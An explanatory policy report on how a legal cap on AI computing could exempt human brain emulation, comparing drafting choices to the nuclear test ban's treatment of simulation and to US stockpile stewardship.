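# Simulation permitted under a ban: lessons from nuclear testing and supercomputer export controls for brain emulation under AI compute limits

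## Why a limit on AI computing could need an exemption for brain emulation

A whole brain emulation is a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to reproduce what that brain does. Nobody has built one of a human brain. Running one would take a very large computer, like those companies use to train AI models. Some researchers want governments to cap the computing used for AI, and two of the best known also hope that scientists will build an emulation while the cap is in force. A cap based only on the number of chips or the amount of arithmetic could stop emulation as well as AI. Governments that wanted to halt AI and still allow emulation would need an exemption, meaning any rule that leaves an activity lawful under a ban.

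### Emulation and simulation

The terms "simulation" and "emulation" are used here as in *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Sandberg and Bostrom took "emulation" from computer science, where an emulator is a program that reproduces another machine's low-level workings, as when a laptop runs games written for an old console. In their usage, a simulation copies only a system's outward results, while an emulation also copies the internal chain of causes, at some chosen level of detail.

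*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the difference between simulation and emulation with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model might imitate the diarist's style convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably invent one. An emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that it had none. Weapons designers and weather forecasters use "simulation" more loosely, for any computer model of a physical process.

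To make an emulation, researchers would record neurons firing in living brains, then preserve a dead brain, image it finely enough to trace its connections, and tune a computer model until its neurons behave like the recorded ones. Sandberg and Bostrom's central hypothesis is that the builders need a complete inventory of the brain's parts and the rules by which each part changes from one moment to the next, but don't need to understand how the whole brain produces intelligence.

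That inventory exists so far only for very small animals. Fruit flies have complete wiring diagrams, but the largest piece of human brain imaged at the same resolution is about one cubic millimetre. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* describes the closest thing to a human-scale model, a 2024 run at Fudan University in China. It simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 GPUs, the graphics processors that also do most AI work. The simulation ran at 1/120 of natural speed, so about five minutes of brain activity took roughly ten hours. The team had to guess most of the wiring from an MRI scan and gave each neuron only a tenth to a fifth of the real number of connections.

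### Why build one during a pause

Scientists have ordinary reasons to want brain emulations, such as testing psychiatric treatments on a model before trying them on patients. The link between emulation and an AI pause comes largely from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects smarter-than-human AI to cause human extinction if developers rush ahead. MIRI seeks an international agreement to halt progress toward such AI. According to its 2024 strategy update, its researchers Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky believe that humans at their current ability should not attempt to align AI (make its goals safe for people). They would prefer that humans first enhance their own minds, for instance by "uploading", an informal name for emulation, and that the resulting smarter people work on alignment.

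Soares also argues that officials might struggle to tell when AI research had become safe to resume. He thinks emulation carries far lower risks and has a much clearer test of success, so a government could more easily judge its progress. His colleagues at the institute differ in how much hope they have for alignment research by unenhanced humans, and the plan has critics outside the institute. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* accepts that a finished emulation would help humanity but warns that a half-finished programme would speed up AI.

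The plan also needs a long pause. Schons thinks a human emulation could arrive within the next few decades, but not the next few years. The halt that MIRI's governance team drafted could last that long. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write of postponing superintelligence for "potentially decades". An exemption for emulation would have to work for about as long.

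### How much computing a human emulation needs

Computation is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each operation is one addition, multiplication or similar step on a number with a decimal point. FLOP counts the total operations, and FLOP/s is the number a machine does per second. Sandberg and Bostrom set out eleven levels of biological detail and, for most of them, estimated how much computation a human brain emulation would need. Participants in their 2007 workshop found three of the levels the most plausible, according to AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, a collection of such estimates.

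| Level of detail | What the model keeps track of | Updates per second | Memory (terabytes) | Speed needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking neural network | 10^11 neurons and 10^15 connections | 1,000 | 8,000 | 10^18 FLOP/s |
| Electrophysiology | The electrical state of 10^15 compartments (short stretches of neuron) | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10^22 FLOP/s |
| Metabolome | 100 chemicals in each of 10^16 compartments | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 10^25 FLOP/s |

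Each computing speed is the product of several inputs. In the electrophysiology case, 10^15 compartments each need about 1,000 operations, 10,000 times a second, which gives about 10^22 operations per second. In the spiking case, with ten operations per connection, the inputs multiply to 10^19, ten times the printed total. Sandberg and Bostrom offered the figures as order-of-magnitude estimates and called them "quite debatable".

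All three speeds assume that the emulation runs in real time, simulating one second of brain activity per second. A slower emulation could run on a slower machine, but it would need the same amount of memory and the same total number of operations to simulate a day of life.

In 2008, the more optimistic price trend implied that $1 million would buy the 10^18 FLOP/s machine by 2019. Even in 2025, it would have taken about $30 million. Scher and colleagues price sixteen of Nvidia's H100 AI chips at about $500,000 that year, and each chip peaks at around 10^15 FLOP/s in the low-precision arithmetic common in AI, so reaching 10^18 would take about a thousand chips.

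Zanichelli and colleagues find that memory and interconnect (the links that carry data between chips) now limit large brain models more than peak arithmetic speed does. Over the past two decades, processors' peak speed has grown about 3-fold every two years, memory bandwidth 1.6-fold and interconnect bandwidth 1.4-fold. This gap severely slows brain models because a standard simulation updates every neuron and connection about 10,000 times a second, and the chips spend much of their time waiting for data. El Capitan, the supercomputer at the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, is fast enough for the first row of the table at 1.74 × 10^18 FLOP/s, but its 5,400 terabytes of fast memory are too little. Schons estimates that even the simplest human-scale model would need about 20,000 GPUs and would still run into the data bottleneck.

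Nobody knows how far a real emulation would exceed that minimum. Zanichelli and colleagues call hardware requirements "radically uncertain" because it is unclear which biological details an emulation can leave out, and they cite a range in the 2008 roadmap from 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s. Their own calculations use two reference models. In the simpler one, neurons add up their inputs and fire at a threshold. The more detailed one divides each neuron into five electrical compartments. Under either model, a fruit fly fits on one modern GPU, a mouse needs a small cluster, and a human needs a large one, within reach of the biggest AI machines, such as xAI's Colossus with its 100,000 H100s. Both models leave out long-term changes in the connections, so the emulated human could not form new memories. The estimates could also be too high, since software that computes only when a neuron fires, instead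 of at every time step, could cut the arithmetic by a few orders of magnitude, although few neuroscience programs work that way yet.

These figures cover only running an emulation. Its builders must first fit it, adjusting its parameters until it matches the biological recordings. Zanichelli and colleagues decline to estimate the computing power that fitting requires, because it varies too much with the model, the data and the method. So there is no usable figure for the stage that most resembles AI training.

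Smaller figures for "the computing power of the brain" also circulate, but many of them are not estimates of what an emulation needs. In Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, Joseph Carlsmith asked how much would be enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software. Carlsmith thought 10^15 FLOP/s was more likely than not enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed. A system that meets this standard can work in any way internally and need not resemble any particular person. An emulation has to carry one individual's memories and habits in a working copy of that individual's circuits, and there is no reason to expect that to take as little computing power. Drafters who took 10^15 FLOP/s as the requirement for an emulation could set an allowance a thousand times too small for even the first row of the table.

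### Two kinds of compute cap

A compute cap is a legal limit on the number of operations used to train an AI system, or on the size or speed of machines that may run unsupervised. Scher and colleagues include both kinds in one draft.

Their first limit, on total operations, forbids training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. For comparison, training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. An emulation running in real time at 10^18 FLOP/s would reach 10^24 operations in under twelve days, and one at 10^22 FLOP/s would take 100 seconds.

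The other limit applies to hardware. Anyone with more than sixteen H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s reach about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s, which is about sixty times too slow for the least demanding human emulation in the table. The limit could also affect mouse emulation, since Schons estimates that the simplest whole-mouse model needs about 20 GPUs. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also combines a cap on training runs with controls on who may operate data-centre-sized clusters.

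A hardware limit applies whatever the hardware is used for, so it also restricts work unrelated to AI. This is much of its appeal to enforcers, because AI chips are expensive and specialised, and an inspector can count them more easily than find out what they are computing. But neuroscientists have moved their brain models onto the same chips, and an inspector would see little difference between a rack of GPUs simulating neurons and one training a chatbot.

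Whether a limit on AI training would apply to brain emulation depends on how the law defines "training" and "AI". Some researchers now fit neuron models by gradient descent, the step-by-step error reduction that also trains AI systems, so a broad definition could cover the fitting of an emulation. It is also hard to say when an emulation's "training" would end. Developers normally train an AI model and then leave its parameters fixed while people use it, but a brain keeps changing its connections, and a faithful emulation would do the same. If the drafters never considered emulation, an official or court would have to decide later whether the limit applied, possibly when an emulation was already partly built.

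### Four ways to write an exemption

Lawyers can write a scope exclusion into any ban by defining the forbidden act narrowly enough to leave out the activity they want to permit. For example, a park that bans motor vehicles lets cyclists in without mentioning them. An AI law would contain a scope exclusion if its definition of an AI system left out models copied from a scanned brain.

A listed exception names the permitted activity. For example, a sign reading "No dogs except guide dogs" allows guide dogs, which the ban would cover if the sign said only "No dogs". The drafters then have to define what qualifies as a guide dog, and whoever enforces the rule has to recognise one.

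Many towns require a permit for a new building but exempt garden sheds below a certain floor area, whatever their use. A threshold like this is simple to apply once the number is settled, but settling it is difficult for brain emulation because plausible estimates of the computing power required range from 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s.

The last device is an end-use condition, which permits a machine only for a stated purpose or a stated kind of user. British farmers, for example, may use lightly taxed red diesel in a tractor but not in the family car. The fuel works equally well in both, so the government has it dyed to let inspectors detect misuse by checking a car's tank. Under a compute cap, the equivalent would be a licence to run a large cluster only for brain emulation, with some means of checking. A single law can combine several of these devices, for example by naming emulation as an exception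 and attaching conditions to the machines.

Governments have faced versions of this choice before with supercomputers. The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which is widely signed but still not in force, forbids nuclear explosions. Since then, the United States has used supercomputer simulations to help maintain its warheads. In the same decade, American officials restricted exports of fast computers, which both foreign weather offices and weapons laboratories could use, and had to decide who could buy which machines and on what terms.

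## The nuclear test ban: explosions forbidden, simulation left lawful

Diplomats negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) between January 1994 and August 1996 at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, a standing body that decides by consensus. A 1963 treaty had already banned nuclear explosions in the air, in space and under water, and the states that were still testing had gradually moved their tests underground. The new treaty would ban underground explosions too.

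The conference's members included the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, the five nuclear-weapon states under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which bars its other parties from having nuclear weapons. All five wanted to maintain their arsenals after the ban. Between them they asked for a threshold, a listed exception, an end-use condition and a scope exclusion, of which only the scope exclusion survived.

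### What Article I forbids

Under Article I of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, each state undertakes "not to carry out any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". It must also prevent nuclear explosions in places it controls, and must not encourage or help anyone else to cause one. The full text of the article, printed in the Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997), doesn't mention computers or simulation. Simulating an explosion on a computer is lawful because it doesn't cause one.

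Evans (2020), in *Remedying the limitations of the CTBT?*, reaches the same result through the standard rules for interpreting treaties, which start from the ordinary meaning of the words. An explosion is a sudden, violent release of energy, and a weapon test checks whether a finished device works. A state therefore breaks the ban by setting off a complete nuclear device, however small the blast, but not by testing components separately or modelling the whole device on a supercomputer. For such a model, weapons scientists combine a warhead's specifications with measurements from past explosions to predict how it would perform, whether the design is old or new.

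Article I leaves much else alone. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article I* reproduces the US government's official analysis of the clause, with a list of activities that the United States might continue:

- computer modelling
- experiments with pulsed reactors and with pulsed electrical power
- laser fusion and similar experiments
- research on the properties of materials, including high explosives and fissile metals
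- hydrodynamic experiments, in which high explosives squeeze metal until it flows like a liquid, including "subcritical" ones that use some fissile material

The analysis describes these as illustrations, so an unlisted activity may still be lawful. Power reactors and particle accelerators are lawful too. The United States also understood Article I to permit designing, developing and producing nuclear weapons without exploding them.

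Even preparing for a test is lawful. Germany and Sweden proposed banning preparations, but four of the nuclear powers and Australia argued that preparations were hard to define and that banning them would make verification more expensive. The United States also objected because it wanted to stay ready to resume testing if it ever withdrew from the treaty.

### Leaving "nuclear explosion" undefined

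The treaty doesn't define a nuclear explosion. According to the US analysis, American officials decided at the outset that a definition was unnecessary and would probably cause problems. The analysis doesn't specify the problems, but its list of permitted activities suggests some. Several of these activities release nuclear energy, so defining an explosion as any release of nuclear energy would have banned them, along with every power station reactor. Setting a minimum amount of energy would have written a permitted yield into a treaty that governments were calling comprehensive.

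Johnson (2009), a disarmament campaigner who reported on the talks from Geneva, gives a less innocent explanation in *Unfinished Business*. She writes that the United States, Russia, Britain and France at first wanted the ambiguity so that they could keep setting off very small nuclear explosions. China asked for precise definitions because it feared that the more advanced powers would exploit any gaps.

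The CTBT does not define "nuclear explosion", so it was unclear whether the treaty banned laser fusion experiments. In these, lasers compress and heat a tiny pellet of fuel until its atoms fuse, as they do in a hydrogen bomb. The burst of energy is nuclear and extremely fast, so it might count as an explosion on a dictionary definition. At a 1975 conference reviewing the NPT, the United States had stated that such an energy source was not a nuclear explosive device if the pellets were millimetre-sized and the energy was designed to be "non-destructively contained within a suitable vessel". Two decades later, American officials applied the same reasoning to the CTBT and concluded that it allowed the National Ignition Facility, a giant laser then being planned.

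For this one technology, the 1975 statement served as a definition, with two physical features that scientists could check, the size of the pellet and the strength of the vessel. But it was an American statement about a different treaty, and the CTBT does not repeat it.

### Thresholds and the move to zero yield

For the first year and a half of negotiations, the five nuclear powers discussed among themselves which small explosions the treaty should allow. Most wanted to continue hydronuclear experiments, in which a chain reaction starts in a warhead's core but releases only a tiny fraction of the weapon's full energy. They differed widely on how much energy to allow. The conference never debated the figures openly, and Johnson gathered those below from reports of the private talks. Yields are given as the weight of TNT that would release the same energy.

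| State | Preferred limit | Multiple of the US figure |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.8 kilograms | 1 |
| Britain | About 45 kilograms | 25 |
| Russia | 10 tonnes | About 5,600 |
| France | 100 to 300 tonnes | About 56,000 to 170,000 |
| China | Perhaps 500 tonnes, if there had to be a threshold | About 280,000 |

The American figure came from a safety standard. US engineers class a warhead as safe if an accident, such as a fall or a bullet strike, has less than a one-in-a-million chance of producing a nuclear yield above the equivalent of 1.8 kilograms of TNT. Officials treated that amount as a margin of error and called it zero. France wanted a much higher limit because it had not yet perfected its simulations and needed data from real explosions. The states' technical needs differed so much that no single limit could satisfy them all.

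In June 1995 news leaked that the US Defense Department was pressing for test explosions of up to 500 tonnes to be allowed, about a thirtieth of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine, physicists at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, had already found that tests of 100 to 200 tonnes would let designers study fusion and partly check new designs for the first stage of a hydrogen bomb. In August the JASON group, scientists who advise the US government, reported that explosions below a kiloton would add little to the safety of existing warheads. Together the two studies undercut the case for allowing small tests, which would have been more useful for developing weapons, which other governments wanted to stop, than for the safety checks that supposedly justified them.

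A threshold would also have made violations harder to detect. The United States conducted its hydronuclear experiments underground at the Nevada test site, and preparations for one could look much like preparations for a full test. Without intrusive inspections, other governments would have struggled to tell whether a state was staying under the limit.

Public anger then increased the pressure for a complete ban. On 13 June 1995 the new French president, Jacques Chirac, announced up to eight more nuclear tests in the Pacific. Shoppers in several countries boycotted French wine, and American campaigners sent more than 35,000 letters and messages to the White House and the Department of Energy. On 10 August France told the conference that it would accept a complete ban. The next day President Bill Clinton committed the United States to "a true zero yield ban", on conditions that included long-term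 funding for a programme to maintain warheads without testing. Britain followed in September. China accepted a ban without any threshold in March 1996, though it still wanted to exempt peaceful explosions. Russia formally agreed in May.

Johnson credits the protests with a decisive part in this. She had earlier coordinated Greenpeace's test-ban campaign, so she may be inclined to see their influence. She also reports that the five powers were deadlocked and the American government was divided, which would have weakened the case for a threshold even without the protests.

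The ban's meaning changed without any change in its wording. In March 1995, Australia proposed the phrase "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", borrowed from the 1963 treaty. The United States then still counted a yield equivalent to 1.8 kilograms of TNT as zero. In August, the United States and France endorsed the same phrase and announced that it banned even the smallest nuclear explosion. The treaty gives no yield figure, so zero yield is an interpretation of Article I, supported by speeches and the negotiating record.

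### An exception for safety tests

Britain proposed a listed exception for nuclear explosions in "exceptional circumstances" to test whether a weapon was safe. France supported it and suggested that each nuclear power might conduct one such test every five or ten years. The two governments argued that they had a particular need for the exception because they had few types of warhead. If the United States or Russia came to doubt one type, it could retire that type and rely on others.

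The other three nuclear powers and every non-nuclear state opposed the exception. Their main objection was that inspectors outside the weapons laboratory could not verify the purpose of a test, because an explosion that showed whether an old warhead was safe would also yield data for improving it. India and Pakistan argued that a government unsure of a weapon's safety should get rid of the weapon.

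Britain withdrew the proposal on 6 April 1995, at the conference's last full session before governments met to decide the future of the NPT. France did not resist. Britain may never have needed the proposal much. It had no test site of its own and depended on the American site in Nevada, so it could hardly have used an exception that the Americans opposed. In June 1994 a British defence minister had told parliament that the country now aimed to use alternatives to testing. Johnson thinks Britain may have maintained the proposal partly to delay the talks and partly to have something to give up.

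France's need was more genuine, and it met that need before the ban took effect, with six explosions between September 1995 and January 1996. These gave its laboratories the data to maintain the arsenal by simulation. The defeat of the safety exception therefore shows only that a weakly supported request failed against nearly universal opposition. The objection about purpose would apply to a stronger request too, whenever the permitted act and the forbidden one look the same to an outside observer.

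### Peaceful nuclear explosions

From the 1950s onwards, American and Soviet engineers tried using nuclear explosives for civilian jobs such as digging. Article V of the NPT, added at Soviet insistence, promises non-nuclear states a share in the "potential benefits" of peaceful nuclear explosions, which the nuclear powers would carry out. No non-nuclear state ever asked for one. The United States ended its programme in 1977, having found that the costs outweighed the benefits. The Soviet Union conducted more than a hundred such explosions, mostly for large excavation and construction projects, before Russia abandoned the practice.

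In the CTBT talks, China sought an end-use condition with supervision. Its draft banned weapon tests of any size but left peaceful nuclear explosions lawful. China's ambassador, Sha Zukang, argued that a populous developing country, short of energy and minerals per head, could not permanently renounce a potentially useful technology. China accepted that states might misuse the right to such explosions, so it proposed to restrict that right to the nuclear powers and to require an application and international on-site monitoring for each explosion.

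The same objection had led negotiators in 1963 to add the words "or any other nuclear explosion" to that year's treaty. Any nuclear explosion could yield military benefits, so a state might pass off a weapon test as civil engineering. The device is essentially the same in either case, and monitors could confirm that it had dug a canal but could not prevent its designers from learning how well it worked. India had shown how loosely the label could be applied when it called its 1974 nuclear explosion peaceful. It now offered an amendment extending China's proposed right to any state that had already conducted a peaceful nuclear explosion, which would have included India alongside the five. China regarded India as a rival and did not welcome its support.

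In February 1996, Iran suggested a compromise under which a state could carry out a peaceful explosion in exceptional circumstances if four-fifths of the treaty's members approved its application. Several delegations liked the plan because they expected no application to win that many votes. Campaigners then pointed out that even an unused procedure could do harm, because an applicant would have to show that its explosion would have no military benefit, and weapons laboratories could keep design teams working on this problem indefinitely. Australia, Canada, Germany, Japan and Mexico led the opposition, and support for the plan faded.

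By then, China had staked so much prestige on the issue that other delegations feared it would reject the treaty without some concession. Canada and China worked out a text that became part of Article VIII, which covers reviews of the treaty. It allows any member to ask a review conference to consider permitting underground nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes. If the conference agrees by consensus, it starts work on an amendment that "shall preclude any military benefits of such nuclear explosions". A separate amendment conference must then approve the change, again by consensus.

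A single state can therefore block the proposal at either stage, and according to the US analysis, no such amendment could pass without American approval. Peaceful explosions remain banned in the meantime. Johnson considers the chance of a change so remote that no laboratory could use it to justify research. The clause gave China a mention of peaceful explosions in the treaty, while the other states could be confident that none would happen.

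### India's objection

India complained that the treaty permitted too much. Its prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, had called in 1954 for a halt to nuclear testing, and the country entered the talks as a supporter. But as the talks went on, the non-aligned countries saw that nuclear powers could continue much of their testing in laboratories and on computers. In the speech *India and the CTBT negotiations*, Ghose (2015), who led the Indian delegation in the final stage, calls "explosion" the crucial word.

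Indonesia was the first to propose deleting the word "explosion" from the phrase "nuclear weapon test explosion". In 1994 it said that the treaty should cover testing by supercomputer simulation, and in June 1995 it proposed a ban on "any nuclear weapon test or any nuclear explosion". That month India offered a different text, adapted from one by the Natural Resources Defense Council. India's text kept the word "explosion" but added a ban on "any release of nuclear energy" caused by bringing together or compressing fissile or fusion material. Read literally, it would have banned hydronuclear experiments and laser fusion but not computer simulation, which releases no nuclear energy. According to Ghose, India later hardened its position and demanded a ban on all tests.

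The demand rested on an argument about fairness. Article I binds every state equally, but simulation is most useful to states that have already exploded many weapons, because their scientists can check their models against the results. The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2016) counts 1,030 nuclear tests by the United States, 715 by the Soviet Union, 210 by France and 45 each by Britain and China. When the treaty was being negotiated, India had conducted one test, and China and France were still testing, France partly to collect data for its simulations. India believed the treaty would permanently divide states by how much they had learned before the ban. Miguel Marín Bosch, the Mexican ambassador who chaired the talks in 1994, shared this suspicion, saying that advanced countries tended to ban a weapon or an activity for everyone once they no longer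 needed it themselves.

Opponents of India's text replied that nobody could enforce it properly. The treaty's monitoring network detects shock waves in the ground, the sea and the air, and radioactive material in the atmosphere. A computer simulation produces none of these. To enforce a ban on simulation, inspectors would have needed access to nuclear weapons laboratories' computers and enough understanding of the programs to tell what they were for. Many delegations thought that even India's narrower text would greatly complicate verification and leave the legal status of civilian research unclear. India wanted to do such research itself, on laser fusion, and in 1996 it slightly changed its text after other states pointed out the problem.

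The test ban's negotiators in Geneva could allow simulation without requiring inspectors to examine computer programs, because an explosion is a separate physical event that instruments can detect from far away. AI training and brain emulation can look alike from outside, so inspectors enforcing a compute cap that exempts emulation would have to examine the programs themselves.

India's argument can also be answered on its substance. Evans argues that simulation and subcritical experiments alone could not make a state fully confident in a new nuclear device. If so, a ban on explosions still limits weapons designers. But Evans also calls the permission for these methods a "loophole" that weakens the treaty as a step towards disarmament, because it helps the nuclear powers keep their existing weapons reliable. India's argument is strongest on this point, since the nuclear powers had insisted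 on being able to maintain their arsenals and accepted wording that let them do it.

India's motives were mixed, however. Ghose admits that India always insisted on keeping its nuclear option open, and cites an account that in 1994 an official committee recommended either testing or preserving the option. In her view, India opposed the treaty perhaps mainly because the five powers lacked a serious commitment to disarmament. *India and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (Mistry, 1998) traces the hardening of India's position to the indefinite extension of the NPT in May 1995 and then to India's 1996 election campaign. After its nuclear tests in May 1998, India announced that it would consider accepting some of the treaty's obligations. Article I still permitted simulation, which suggests that this permission alone had not kept India out.

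The quarrel nonetheless did lasting damage. In August 1996, India used the consensus rule to stop the conference from adopting the treaty. Australia then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which approved it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3. A clause on entry into force caused more trouble than the veto. Britain, China, Russia and Pakistan had insisted that India must join before the treaty could take effect, and the final text requires ratification by 44 named states, including India. India had already withdrawn its monitoring stations in protest at an earlier version. Mistry finds that India came to object more strongly to this clause than to the treaty's scope.

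The treaty has still not entered into force after thirty years. By August 2016, 36 of the 44 states whose ratification it requires had ratified it, and India, Pakistan and North Korea had not even signed. Russia, one of the 36, revoked its ratification in 2023. The United States has never ratified because the Senate voted the treaty down in 1999, 51 to 48. India's refusal is therefore only one of several obstacles. The drafters could have prevented any single state from blocking the treaty by requiring a certain number of ratifications without specifying which states.

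### Subcritical experiments and suspected small explosions

The negotiators left the key term undefined, which allowed five nuclear powers with very different laboratories to accept the same wording. This also avoided a public debate over a list of permitted weapons work, which the non-nuclear states would probably have contested item by item. But it left later governments to argue about which experiments count as explosions.

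The argument started before the treaty was finished. In November 1995 the US Department of Energy announced a series of subcritical experiments, to begin in June 1996. In such an experiment, chemical explosives shock a piece of plutonium arranged so that some atoms may split but any chain reaction dies out. Scientists learn how the metal behaves under pressure and changes with age. Egypt, Pakistan and Sri Lanka criticised the plan at the conference, and Egypt, Iran and three African states briefly took up Indonesia's wording after Indonesia had dropped it.

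According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States held 28 subcritical experiments between 1997 and August 2014, and Russia reportedly held some as well. The United States argues that these experiments cannot produce a self-sustaining chain reaction and so cannot be nuclear explosions. Evans finds that legal scholars generally accept this argument. Criticality is a sensible place to draw the line because it is a physical difference rather than an agreed quantity of energy. But Article I does not mention chain reactions, and the American experiments take place at the Nevada site where the United States used to explode weapons. Other governments cannot easily confirm that a particular experiment stayed subcritical.

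In 2017, states that wanted a wider ban adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. It forbids its members to "develop" nuclear weapons as well as to test them, and Evans argues that the ban on development best covers simulation and subcritical experiments. No state with nuclear weapons has joined, so the treaty does not restrict the laboratories that do this work.

More recent disputes concern suspected explosions too small to detect easily. In May 2019 the director of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, Robert Ashley, said that Russia had "probably" carried out extremely low-yield nuclear tests at its Arctic site on Novaya Zemlya, but he offered no evidence. In April 2020 the United States said that China might have conducted secret tests at Lop Nur, its desert test site, and cited increased digging and the use of chambers to contain explosions. During the treaty negotiations,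 Western delegations had suspected Russia of seeking wording that would allow contained explosions.

Such tests may have limited military value. A panel of the US National Academy of Sciences concluded in 2002 that America's adversaries could not significantly advance their nuclear weapons through explosions too small to detect. But the accusations are hard to settle, because digging and sealed chambers could serve either lawful subcritical work or a small nuclear explosion. The treaty allows an on-site inspection if at least 30 members of its Executive Council vote for it, but no state can request one until the treaty enters into force.

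## Stockpile stewardship: supercomputers in return for ending tests

The test ban left simulation lawful, but in 1992 the American weapons laboratories could not yet simulate a warhead well enough to do without test explosions. For nearly half a century they had resolved doubts about a weapon by exploding one. *The Big Science of Stockpile Stewardship* (Reis, Hanrahan and Levedahl, 2016) reports that they did so about once a week at the height of the Cold War. To stop testing, the government had to build a substitute and persuade the people who relied on tests to accept it. It created stockpile stewardship, a programme that maintains nuclear weapons through simulation and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. Its planners expected it to cost about as much as testing had.

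### From moratorium to programme

The United States conducted its last nuclear test in Nevada in September 1992. On 2 October President George H. W. Bush signed a spending bill that contained the Hatfield-Exon-Mitchell amendment. According to the Congressional Research Service, the amendment banned tests until July 1993, set conditions on any tests after that, and prohibited them after September 1996 unless another country tested. It also required the president to report every year on a plan for reaching a comprehensive test ban treaty by September 1996.

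Congress had therefore allowed some tests for about three more years, but President Clinton never carried any out. In July 1993 he said that more tests would have advantages for safety and reliability, but would undercut American efforts against proliferation and lead other countries to resume testing. He extended the moratorium and promised to "explore other means of maintaining our confidence" in the weapons. In January 1995 his administration announced that the moratorium would last until a test ban treaty took effect. The treaty still has not taken effect, so the moratorium has depended on each president's choice.

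Congress soon gave the "other means" a legal basis. Section 3138 of the defence authorisation act for 1994 set up a Stockpile Stewardship Program to preserve the country's "core intellectual and technical competencies" in nuclear weapons. The act listed weapons design among these competencies, alongside manufacturing, reliability assessment and certification, so from the start it protected the skill of designing warheads as well as the warheads themselves.

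Victor Reis, who became assistant secretary of energy for defence programmes in August 1993, turned the statute into a plan. He oversaw Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, the laboratories that design the nuclear parts of warheads, and Sandia, which engineers the rest. Reis had instructions to shrink the weapons complex, and he knew that Clinton wanted a test-ban treaty. He recalled in 2005 that his first task was to save the laboratories, and that the treaty gave him a reason to do so.

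A small team from the laboratories, chaired by Reis, proposed a large new research facility and a high-performance computer for each laboratory. They estimated that the plan would cost $4 billion to $5 billion a year for ten years. The people with the most to lose from a test ban thus designed the replacement for testing. This helped persuade them to accept the ban, but it also gave them a financial interest in judging the replacement a success.

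### The six safeguards

When Clinton endorsed a zero-yield treaty on 11 August 1995, he attached six "safeguards", steps the United States would take on its own to protect its position under the ban. The idea dates from 1963, when the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, feared that a partial test ban would cause "euphoria" and lower the country's guard. They backed it on four conditions, including an aggressive programme of underground tests. President Kennedy's written assurances won over the Republican leader in the Senate, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. The Congressional Research Service explains that safeguards are appealing because senators can bargain over them, whereas debating a treaty's merits changes few votes.

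*Fact Sheet*, from the State Department's International Information Programs office, contains the text of the 1995 list. Each item addressed an objection that someone influential had raised in 1963 or 1995.

| Safeguard | Objection it answered | Whom it had to win over |
|---|---|---|
| A stewardship programme with a broad range of experiments | Ageing weapons would become unreliable | Defence officials and sceptical senators |
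| Modern laboratories that attract and keep scientists | Expertise would drain away | The laboratories and the Joint Chiefs |
| A basic ability to resume testing | The treaty might collapse and leave the country unprepared | The Joint Chiefs |
| Research on detecting nuclear tests | Other states could hide small explosions | Critics of verification |
| Better intelligence on foreign nuclear programmes | Rivals could advance unnoticed | Critics of verification and the Joint Chiefs |
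| Readiness to leave the treaty if a critical type of weapon could no longer be certified | A serious fault might require a test | The Defense Department |

Critics of verification included the conservative Heritage Foundation. Its *Will America Remain a Nuclear Power?* argued that other countries could conduct very small tests undetected, so a ban would in practice restrict only the United States. Clinton partly agreed, admitting that existing monitoring would not reliably detect such tests, and promised research to improve it.

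The sixth safeguard replaced the 500-tonne threshold that the Defense Department had wanted. Robert Bell, the White House arms control official, explained the department's reasoning in *Press Briefing by Special Assistant to the President for Defense Policy* (1995). Every agency agreed that the country would need no tests once stewardship was complete, in about ten years. The department worried that before then, engineers might find a fault so basic that they had to redesign a weapon the country could not do without. They would then want to test the new version at least as far as its "boost" phase, when fusion fuel adds to the power of the first stage, which would require a yield of about 500 tonnes.

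Bell thought the chance of negotiating such a limit was very remote. Clinton instead said that in this emergency he would be prepared to withdraw under the treaty's "supreme national interest" clause and test. The Independent reported at the time that he had overruled his Pentagon advisers, but Bell denied this and described the decision as a unanimous recommendation. The department did not get the allowance it asked for, but it kept a way to test in the one case it had described. This was better for other governments than a threshold, which would have let every nuclear power test up to the limit every year without giving a reason.

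The safeguards were only presidential policy. In 1999 Senate Democrats tried to bind later presidents by writing the safeguards into the resolution approving the treaty, but that version failed along with the treaty. Stewardship continued because it had its own statute and budget.

### Reis's ten-year window

The computing part of stewardship was the Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative (ASCI). Reis presented it to laboratory scientists and computer companies at a workshop in Santa Fe in September 1994. "We have a 10-year window," he told them. If the simulations were not good enough by then, the laboratories would have to resume testing, which he thought would probably be impossible.

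The planners set 2005 as the date for a first full simulation capability because both the warheads and the scientists who had run underground tests were ageing. Many warheads had already outlived their intended lifetimes, and nobody knew how decades of radioactivity would affect the parts inside. Most of the scientists would retire within about ten years, and their experience was essential for judging whether a simulation agreed with the old test data.

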